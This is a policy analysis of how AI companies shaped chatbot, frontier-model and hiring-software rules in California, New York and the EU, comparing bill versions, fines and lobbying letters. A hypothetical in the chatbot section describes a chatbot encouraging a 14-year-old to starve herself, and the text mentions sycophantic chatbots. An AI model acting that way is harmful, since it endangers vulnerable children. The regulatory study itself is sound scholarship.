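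Common Sense Media's audit system would have given the state more control. California's Department of Justice would have sorted products into four levels of risk, had the high-risk ones assessed before and after release, and published summaries of the audits. The joint measure kept annual audits and required the attorney general to write rules on auditors' independence and competence, but did not let those rules require a license or certificate. Full reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, with only "high-level summaries" published for each company.

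### Whose wording survived

Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had "authored" the joint measure. Legally, the text was an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, and OpenAI's lawyer remained its official proponent. The measure falls somewhere between company-drafted and independent.

The joint measure kept most of Common Sense Media's subjects, including outside audits, limits on selling children's data, and a role for the state in writing rules, none of which appeared in OpenAI's December measure. But it dropped the ban on chatbots capable of harm, the state certification of auditors, and the $25,000 penalties, along with unrelated provisions on phones in classrooms. It kept the two-thirds rule and the clause voiding any rival measure with fewer votes, but no longer named a specific rival.

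Some of the new duties matched products OpenAI already had or had announced. In September 2025, after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company, it said it would let parents link their accounts to their children's, switch off features such as memory, and receive alerts if a child was in acute distress. The joint measure required parental controls over memory and alerts to parents with linked accounts. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this kind of match. But advocates for children would have wanted the same tools, so the match doesn't show which side asked for them.

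OpenAI's December text and Common Sense Media's measure had both let families sue to enforce all of their main duties. OpenAI's text copied its right to sue from SB 243, which let an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Common Sense Media's measure offered much more. But under the joint measure, only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported. The joint measure also barred lawsuits that used the new duties as grounds for a claim under California's unfair competition law. Parents could still sue for actual harm under other state laws, but the clause preserving that right mentioned only individual claims, not class actions.

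OpenAI's behavior here fits the earlier prediction that a large developer would accept duties to test and document but resist expensive penalties and lawsuits. OpenAI also made its concession on audits five weeks after the December text, so that text was not a final statement of what the company would accept.

### From the ballot to the legislature

The joint measure never reached voters. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California said the measure would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In March, a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California".

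Common Cause's *Concerns Parents and Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) argued that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, was probably exempt from the ban on selling children's data, which applied only to a "business" as state privacy law defines it. This is doubtful, because OpenAI had moved its commercial operations into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025. Common Cause had a stronger objection to the exemption for "business purposes", a broad category that would have let companies share sensitive conversations without a parent's consent.

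Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and the legislature took over. Industry groups also preferred the legislative route. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition, contrasted the ballot proposals with the legislature, where everyone could "have a seat at the table".

The campaign for the initiative failed, but legislators set out to build on its framework, which OpenAI had helped to shape, in SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, and a parallel Assembly bill. The June version of SB 1119 kept some of the initiative's wording. Both texts required a company's risk assessment to consider "known vulnerabilities of children" and "empirical data from actual use", and both required "timely in-service support" for a child who mentioned suicide.

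Legislators changed the most consequential parts. By June, the bill's definition of harm included severe psychological harm, financial harm, discrimination and serious intrusions on privacy. The bill limited minors to two hours a day with a chatbot and required deletion of their conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. It banned "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning flattery intended to keep a child engaged and likely to impair the child's judgment. It gave families a right to sue over any violation that caused actual harm.

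A hypothetical case illustrates the size of these differences in enforcement. In 40 conversations, a chatbot encourages a 14-year-old girl to starve herself, and her treatment and other losses come to $200,000. The company is careless but does not intend the harm. This example assumes that a court counts each conversation as one violation and that starvation dieting is among the harmful behaviors in Common Sense Media's measure.

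| Text | Most the state could collect in penalties | Most the family could claim under the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Nothing | Probably nothing, since it has no duty on eating disorders |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Joint measure, January 2026 | $40,000 | Nothing |
| SB 1119, June 2026 | $200,000 | $200,000, plus any punitive damages |

Under either text, the family could still bring an ordinary lawsuit for the $200,000, but it would have to prove the company liable without relying on the new rules. The joint measure's $40,000 would be negligible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue unless the same failure affected thousands of children.

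Trade associations asked for less regulation than OpenAI did. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed the audits in SB 1119 and noted that legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 243 after hearing from industry. OpenAI had accepted audits in January and later listed them among the provisions it strongly supported. Carpenter and Moss's account of capture would predict this division. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained that audits and yearly risk assessments would cost small companies disproportionately.

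Some of the industry's criticism was practical. TechNet noted that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose systems, so the time limits would also apply to a 17-year-old using one for schoolwork. The Chamber's coalition thought companies could not tell in advance what would cause severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", because children vary widely in age and resilience. Neither objection applies to the audits or the right to sue, which the same groups also opposed.

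On 28 August, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Politico also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two did not speak directly, and nobody has shown that Altman caused the change.

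OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August. O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, listed age checks, audits, parental tools and limits on advertising among the requirements it strongly supported, but not the daily time limits or the right to sue. O'Leary also praised policymakers for trying to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory, which the bill's June version would have switched off by default for minors. Two weeks before the endorsement, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically places users it estimates to be under 18 into a protected version, so the company had already built much of what it was asking the governor to require.

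Newsom signed the bill on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI. The law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm, and exposes companies to liability if they fail to act, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that companies must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The second option closes the gap in OpenAI's December text, under which a company could avoid most duties by not finding out which users were children.

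Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, describes OpenAI's part in the negotiations as a new approach to state regulation. This is a large change from the company's opposition to AB 1064 a year earlier, but it came after a failed ballot campaign and several lawsuits, and after the Senate had passed a version of the bill 39 to 0. By then OpenAI had little chance of stopping a law and more to gain from influencing its details. Other companies have also tried to influence state chatbot rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies want wording that would exempt some of their key products.

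### When a person clicks the button

The dispute over automated decisions also centers on exemptions. The Record's 2024 investigation found that bills in several states resembled the text Workday had been promoting, which covered software only if it was "the controlling factor" in a decision. Colorado's law of the same year, SB 24-205, instead used "substantial factor", which it defined as a factor that an AI system generates, that assists in making a decision, and that can alter the outcome.

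Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for five nursing jobs. Software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 60. A recruiter spends 20 seconds on each file before clicking "accept" or "reject", and follows the software's recommendation on 392 of them. One rejected applicant is an experienced nurse who scored 52 because she had taken two years off to care for her father.

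If the law covers only a controlling factor, the hospital can point to the eight times the recruiter overruled the software. A regulator could reply that 98% agreement shows the software was really deciding. But the recruiter might have agreed because the recommendations were good, so the two sides would have to argue over how each employer made its decisions. Under Workday's wording, that argument might never take place, because a maker that sold the product as advice could say it was never meant to be the controlling factor.

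Under Colorado's definition, the law clearly applies because the score assisted the decision and could have changed it. The hospital would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, tell the nurse why it rejected her, and give her a way to appeal, with human review where feasible.

The recruiter's 400 clicks take a little over two hours. If that is enough to exempt the software from the law, an employer can easily avoid audits and appeals while leaving nearly every decision to the software, and the recruiter's review, meant as a safeguard, would mainly protect the employer.

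A law can also cover too much. If it applies to any software that is "a factor", it might cover a recruiter who spent an hour on the nurse's file and glanced at her score at the end. Employers would then have to assess many tools that hardly affect anyone. Colorado's drafters anticipated part of this problem by exempting ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they become a substantial factor in a decision. The word "controlling" avoids the problem, but it excludes most of the cases in which software does the sorting and a person signs off.

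The AI Civil Rights Act, the federal bill that follows the Lawyers' Committee's model, went further than Colorado's law. It would cover algorithms that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or housing, require independent evaluation before a company used one, and let injured people sue. Colorado's law left enforcement to the attorney general and, like Workday's text, had no private right of action. The lack of that right therefore doesn't show that a company drafted the text, since legislators may give up lawsuits to pass a bill with a broad definition.

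Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to agree on a replacement in a special session in August 2025. Consumer advocates wanted developers to share liability with the businesses that use their software, and technology companies resisted. The talks failed, and legislators only delayed the law until 30 June 2026. They revised it in 2026, so the 2024 definition is better evidence of what they first thought necessary than of what employers must now do.

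Companies also had different interests in the dispute over liability. An employer that buys hiring software would benefit if the developer had to share the cost of a lawsuit, while the developer would prefer the employer to pay. Workday's definition would help both, because neither has duties under the law if a person always makes the decision.

### What a pair of texts can show

A count of topics would give OpenAI's December measure and the joint measure the same score on the right to sue, though the joint measure did not extend that right to any of the new duties. Similarly, "human review" in a hiring bill can be a protection for applicants or the reason the bill doesn't apply to them. Dated pairs of texts can also show what a company gave up and what it kept. OpenAI dropped its opposition to audits in five weeks, which suggests it cared less about audits than about who could sue.

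But there are few such pairs, and they are not a random sample. Reporters and advocates investigated these texts because they were already controversial. If a software company quietly accepts an advocacy group's wording, there is no rival text and probably no news story. The chatbot case is also unusual because children had died and OpenAI was defending itself in court, which gave it stronger reasons to compromise than a company usually has.

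The text that a company's draft is compared with is not a neutral standard either. Common Sense Media based its measure on a bill that the governor had just vetoed as too broad, and it gave up the broadest part within three months. OpenAI's December measure looks extremely weak next to Common Sense Media's, but its duties look almost the same as those in SB 243, which legislators had written and passed only weeks earlier.

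## Before and after lobbying: how bills and codes were amended

Rival texts, such as the two ballot measures on chatbots, differ partly because their drafters wanted different laws from the start. Successive versions of one bill avoid this problem because they share a sponsor and a subject, and dated letters can show who asked for each change. California's SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, has an unusually full record of versions and letters.

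### Fifteen requests on SB 1047

By 3 July 2024, legislators had amended Senator Scott Wiener's bill eight times. The version from that date, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state agency that could change the coverage threshold and issue safety guidance. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and an executive would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The state could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation, even if nobody was harmed.

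Not all earlier amendments weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed several to "clarify and strengthen" it, including one to remove an exemption that gave some models lighter duties.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee and promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, but applying it to a first product launch "uncovered many ambiguities". The company therefore wanted each developer to write its own protocol. The state would check that developers published their protocols, followed them and described them honestly. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

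Legislators amended the bill in mid-August and passed it at the end of the month.

| Provision | Bill on 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state agency | Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, but an existing agency gets its main powers |
| Fines before any harm | For any violation | Only for having no protocol, ignoring it or lying about it, or for an imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent threat |
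| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the protocol's quality | As Anthropic asked |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | Remove the crime | Removed |
| Published price lists | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Wide protection, including contractors' staff | Employees only, on fewer subjects | Mostly kept |
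| Outside audits | From 2028 | No specific request | From 2026 |

The California Legislature at least partly adopted ten of the fifteen changes that Anthropic proposed in its letter. In a later letter to Newsom, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

Most of the fifteen changes would have lowered developers' costs, but two would have raised them. Anthropic wanted developers to publish their protocols, which the July bill only required them to file with the state. It also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe that somebody else had partly caused, such as an attack by a terrorist using the model. Some of the cost-saving requests plausibly came from engineering experience. For example, the July bill required developers to list every test in advance, which they can't do because a training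 run can last months. Such experience is a weaker explanation for the request to protect fewer whistleblowers.

The August amendments also tightened the bill in places. They replaced the July bill's guidance for auditors with binding rules and added fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresent their findings, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The amendments also let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred, a change Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". The July bill had allowed such orders only for a model that had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

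The final bill was more lenient on fines than Anthropic had requested. According to Calvin, it allowed fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. If a developer published a false account of its safety tests but caused neither, the attorney general could therefore have asked a judge to order a correction but could not have fined the developer. Anthropic's version would have let the state punish the developer for the false account.

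### Who caused the August amendments?

There is good evidence that companies influenced these amendments. *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Campus Technology, 2024) reports that Wiener announced he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". But the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also criticised the bill, and sent Newsom their "serious concerns" on 15 August, the day the amended bill left its Assembly committee.

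The Appropriations Committee also had its own reason to drop the new agency, the Frontier Model Division. The committee considers what bills cost the state, and Pluribus News pointed out that removing the division would probably make the bill cheaper. A member might have voted for the same change without seeing Anthropic's letter.

The clause on reasonable care seems easier to trace to Anthropic because it has nothing to do with the state's budget, but legislators may have moved their own idea to a more prominent place. The July bill had already required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that considered the "rigor and quality" of a developer's protocol.

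Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, although it had passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press. The veto went further than Anthropic had asked, since the company had told him that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". CSIS, however, describes significant opposition from the rest of the industry. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection reads like an argument for a broader law, but it is a poor guide to what he would accept, because a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties are also limited to the largest models and developers.

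### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025, before legislators settled the final text of SB 53. The report is therefore the kind of outside standard that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires, although Anthropic said the group included industry experts as well as academics.

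Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. The bill was close to industry practice from the beginning, as his office said it "codifies" safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily. The first version did not require outside audits. CSIS found that legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025, a month after the report, and removed it before the final vote.

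The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded the late changes and the reason for them in its 11 September analysis. The table compares some of these changes with the experts' advice.

| Subject | Expert report | SB 53 before the late changes | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Use independent evaluators | Audits from 2030 | Developers say whether they used an evaluator |
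| Changing who is covered | Be able to update thresholds and replace the measures | Attorney general could change the definition | A state department advises the legislature |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | More incidents counted | Both kinds of report, but most incidents count only if they hurt someone |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them | Contractors included | Only employees who work on severe risks |

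Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had planned to make developers publish assessments of the models they use internally, but the final text has developers send confidential summaries to the state instead.

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Nearly all the opponents it named were business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended.

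This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than most evidence about AI laws. The experts had described what would serve the public, the bill then moved away from their advice on audits and updating, and the legislators' own staff attributed the changes to the opposition. But the analysis doesn't match each change to the group that wanted it. The experts had also favored outside evaluation in general, which need not mean a compulsory audit. And some late amendments followed their advice, including the one that let members of the public report incidents.

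The industry was also divided. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. Legislators had just removed a similar power to satisfy the bill's opponents.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024. Developers write their own frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking those frameworks or lying about them. The law creates no new regulator, gives developers fifteen days to report most incidents, and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower clause. But it doesn't include the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe that its poor protocol helped cause.

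In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little worse than public disapproval. SB 53's fines don't solve this problem, because a company that commits to very little can easily keep its commitments. On liability, SB 53, which advocacy groups sponsored and legislators wrote, is weaker than what Anthropic had proposed the year before.

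### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can negotiate changes, called chapter amendments, with legislative leaders after a bill passes. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing almost the whole text with California's SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators initially refused but won some provisions back, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026.

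| Provision | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as agreed in December | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some cheaper models | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as RAISE in December |
| Harm threshold | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 50 deaths or $1 billion | 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
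| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Releasing a model that poses too much risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| New state office | None | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services | None |

The figures for coverage and harm come from CSIS and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and those for fines come from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

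The new revenue test, the lower fines and the loss of the ban made the law easier on developers, and all three changes matched California's law. The new harm threshold also matched California's, but it made the law stricter, because developers now have to plan for disasters that kill half as many people. Legislators also added loss of control to the list of dangers, as California had. A company dictating amendments is unlikely to have asked for either of these last two changes, so copying California's law explains the amendments as a whole better than lobbying in Albany does.

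Industry still got much of what it wanted because legislatures copied from one another. California had changed the revenue test and maximum fine in SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and New York adopted both new figures. The House discussion draft of June 2026 also borrowed from SB 53. A concession that business groups win in one legislature can therefore spread to others where they never asked for it.

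CSIS offers clearer evidence of industry pressure on another provision. An early version of RAISE required outside evaluations, which met "fierce opposition" and disappeared.

Hochul gave a different reason for the rewrite. She wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She may also have worried about a federal challenge. She signed the bill eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A law resembling California's would have given New York an ally in court.

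At least one of the deleted clauses had a technical flaw. The June bill covered some cheap models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. CSIS observes that the clause would have missed small, dangerous models that developers could make in other ways, and thinks legislators probably realized this. But removing the clause left out all the cheap models. A test based on what a model can do would have fixed the flaw while still covering cheap models.

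### How much the lower fines matter

The cuts in fines change little for the largest developers, even though they look dramatic. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier can earn $50 million by skipping its safety tests and releasing a model a month early, with a 25% chance that the government finds out. In this example, it spent $1 billion on computing to train the model, and nobody is hurt or in immediate danger.

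| Text | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in July 2024, first violation | $100 million | $25 million |
| SB 1047 in July 2024, later violation | $300 million | $75 million |
| SB 1047 as passed | None | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE before the cuts, first violation | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE after the cuts, first violation | $1 million | $250,000 |

Only the July version of SB 1047 could have made the early release unprofitable, and only for a developer that had already broken the law once. A $10 million fine would have deterred a company that stood to gain less than $2.5 million, but many such companies fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. The more important change came in August 2024, when legislators limited SB 1047's fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Those fines still grew with the cost of training the model, whereas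 SB 53 and RAISE set fixed maximums.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high risk", such as software that selects job applicants. In 2022, European legislators were debating whether general-purpose models belonged in that class. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. Perrigo obtained it for TIME through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

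OpenAI objected to a draft rule from the EU's member governments. The rule exempted a general-purpose system if its developer prohibited high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that studied its users and discovered that some employers were secretly screening applicants with its model would lose its exemption, while a developer that never looked would keep it. OpenAI proposed to exempt developers that prohibited high-risk uses, regularly checked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The proposal served OpenAI, which said it already did these things, but it also fixed a mistake in the draft.

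In the paper, OpenAI also asked Parliament to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their text could pass for a person's. It wanted to make safety improvements without waiting for a new official assessment each time. It requested exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job advertisement or exam questions that a person then reviews.

In its June 2023 text, Parliament gave OpenAI much of what the company wanted. It no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it left out the amendment on human-sounding text. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Like Workday's "controlling factor", the exemption excuses software when a person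 makes the final choice.

Parliament still had to negotiate this text with the member governments, although TIME called it final, and the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024. By then it contained duties that OpenAI's paper had not proposed. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. OpenAI had offered regular risk checks in exchange for an exemption, and the Act made similar checks compulsory for the largest models.

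OpenAI's paper can't explain those new duties. OpenAI sent it two months before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. Parliament responded by creating a separate category for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

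It is also hard to say how much the paper influenced the parts of the Act that OpenAI liked. The Act might have looked much the same without the paper, because Google and Microsoft had already lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and CSIS reports that the member governments were reluctant from the start to regulate frontier developers. OpenAI said it wrote the paper because policymakers asked for its views.

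### The European code of practice

Thirteen independent experts, with input from over 1,000 participants, wrote the code of practice that details the Act's duties for frontier developers, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The early drafts are therefore closer to independently drafted rules than to company-drafted ones.

Companies attacked the drafts of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government also sent the European Commission a letter against the code.

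The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that signatories only had to consider. That month, members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

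CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that in April, Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access to the drafting. Access gives a company a chance to influence a text but doesn't prove that it did. The change on discrimination is better evidence of influence, because it narrowed the code soon after companies had complained that the code was too broad. But the experts also had a legal reason for caution, since companies argued that parts of the code went beyond the Act it was meant to explain.

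The final code of July 2025 always requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity and ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for damage to health, property or the environment. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five measures on copyright, which the American frontier laws do not cover.

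The code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified expert. The second exception gives a developer little reason to search hard. Even so, the code is stricter than the laws in California and New York, which require only disclosure. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the experts' work on reducing technical risks, defended the requirement by saying that companies should not "grade their own homework".

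The day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI later signed, as did Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the final code still contained duties the company had tried to remove. The other companies' signatures are weaker evidence of whether they got the changes they wanted, because signing gives a developer a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses also pressed the Commission to postpone enforcement, and that the Commission refused.

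Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that European industry thought the final code went too far, while some civil-society groups complained about weak transparency and companies' influence. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the experts found a fair balance, since a group that expects to bargain will complain about almost any text. Not all business leaders blamed regulation. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* cites Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, who thought Europe's main problems were fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI.

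### Enacted law as a yardstick

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to industry practice became law. This finding rests on few cases. Only six of the nine texts it compared were state bills, and a governor vetoed only one of them, SB 1047. The finding is more convincing for individual provisions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes that duty. RAISE lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and both RAISE and SB 53 lost their compulsory outside checks.

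Illinois is the main exception. Its SB 315 made audits compulsory in 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, months after New York and California had settled for disclosure. A clause's failure in one year is therefore weak evidence that companies will always be able to block it.

CSIS attributes the pattern to more than lobbying. It describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on several texts at once and learned from each other. It also suggests a "lock-in effect" in which other states had an easy model to follow once California had passed a law that few people strongly opposed.

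An enacted law that already contains concessions to companies is not a neutral standard for judging a company's draft, even though legislators wrote it. Anthropic's 2026 framework gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, which matches SB 53 but is lax compared with the 72 hours SB 1047 allowed. Similarly, the $1 billion damage threshold in Anthropic's October bill came from California law, but SB 1047 had set the figure at $500 million.

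The strictest early draft isn't a neutral standard either. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The California expert report is a better standard than either bill, although it doesn't specify how large fines should be or how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

Comparing versions of a bill can exaggerate a company's influence. If a sponsor included a clause only to trade it away later, a company that asked for its removal will appear to have won a concession. A company's letter is stronger evidence of influence when legislators adopt its unusual wording or make a change that nobody else wanted. Most of the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 don't pass that test, because start-ups, open-source developers and members of Congress were also complaining about the bill.

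The method can also miss influence completely, since it detects only changes made after the first version. It would have found no influence in SABMiller's alcohol policies, because the company's wording was in the text from the beginning. SB 53 is a milder case of the same problem. Wiener started from commitments that AI companies had already made, so they had no need to ask for an amendment letting each developer write its own safety rules.

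## Voluntary frameworks scored against outside criteria

Wiener could build SB 53 on companies' commitments because companies had been making them since 2023. Companies alone decide what their safety frameworks say, so the frameworks show how companies write rules without changes from legislators or opponents. Researchers have since graded both the commitments and how well companies kept them.

### From eight commitments to the 2026 Accord

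In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, help people recognize AI-generated images and sound, and report what their models can and can't do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

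The July text applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to follow it. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that only four had done so by September 2024 and that 13 others had promised to follow by February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025. Six companies that had signed in Seoul, including Mistral, still had none.

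On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

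The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

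The public can't read every voluntary text. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to release a separate framework for government review of frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The administration had kept the framework confidential, so nobody outside the process can compare its wording with other texts.

### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

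Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The researchers did not count leaks or news reports.

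The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

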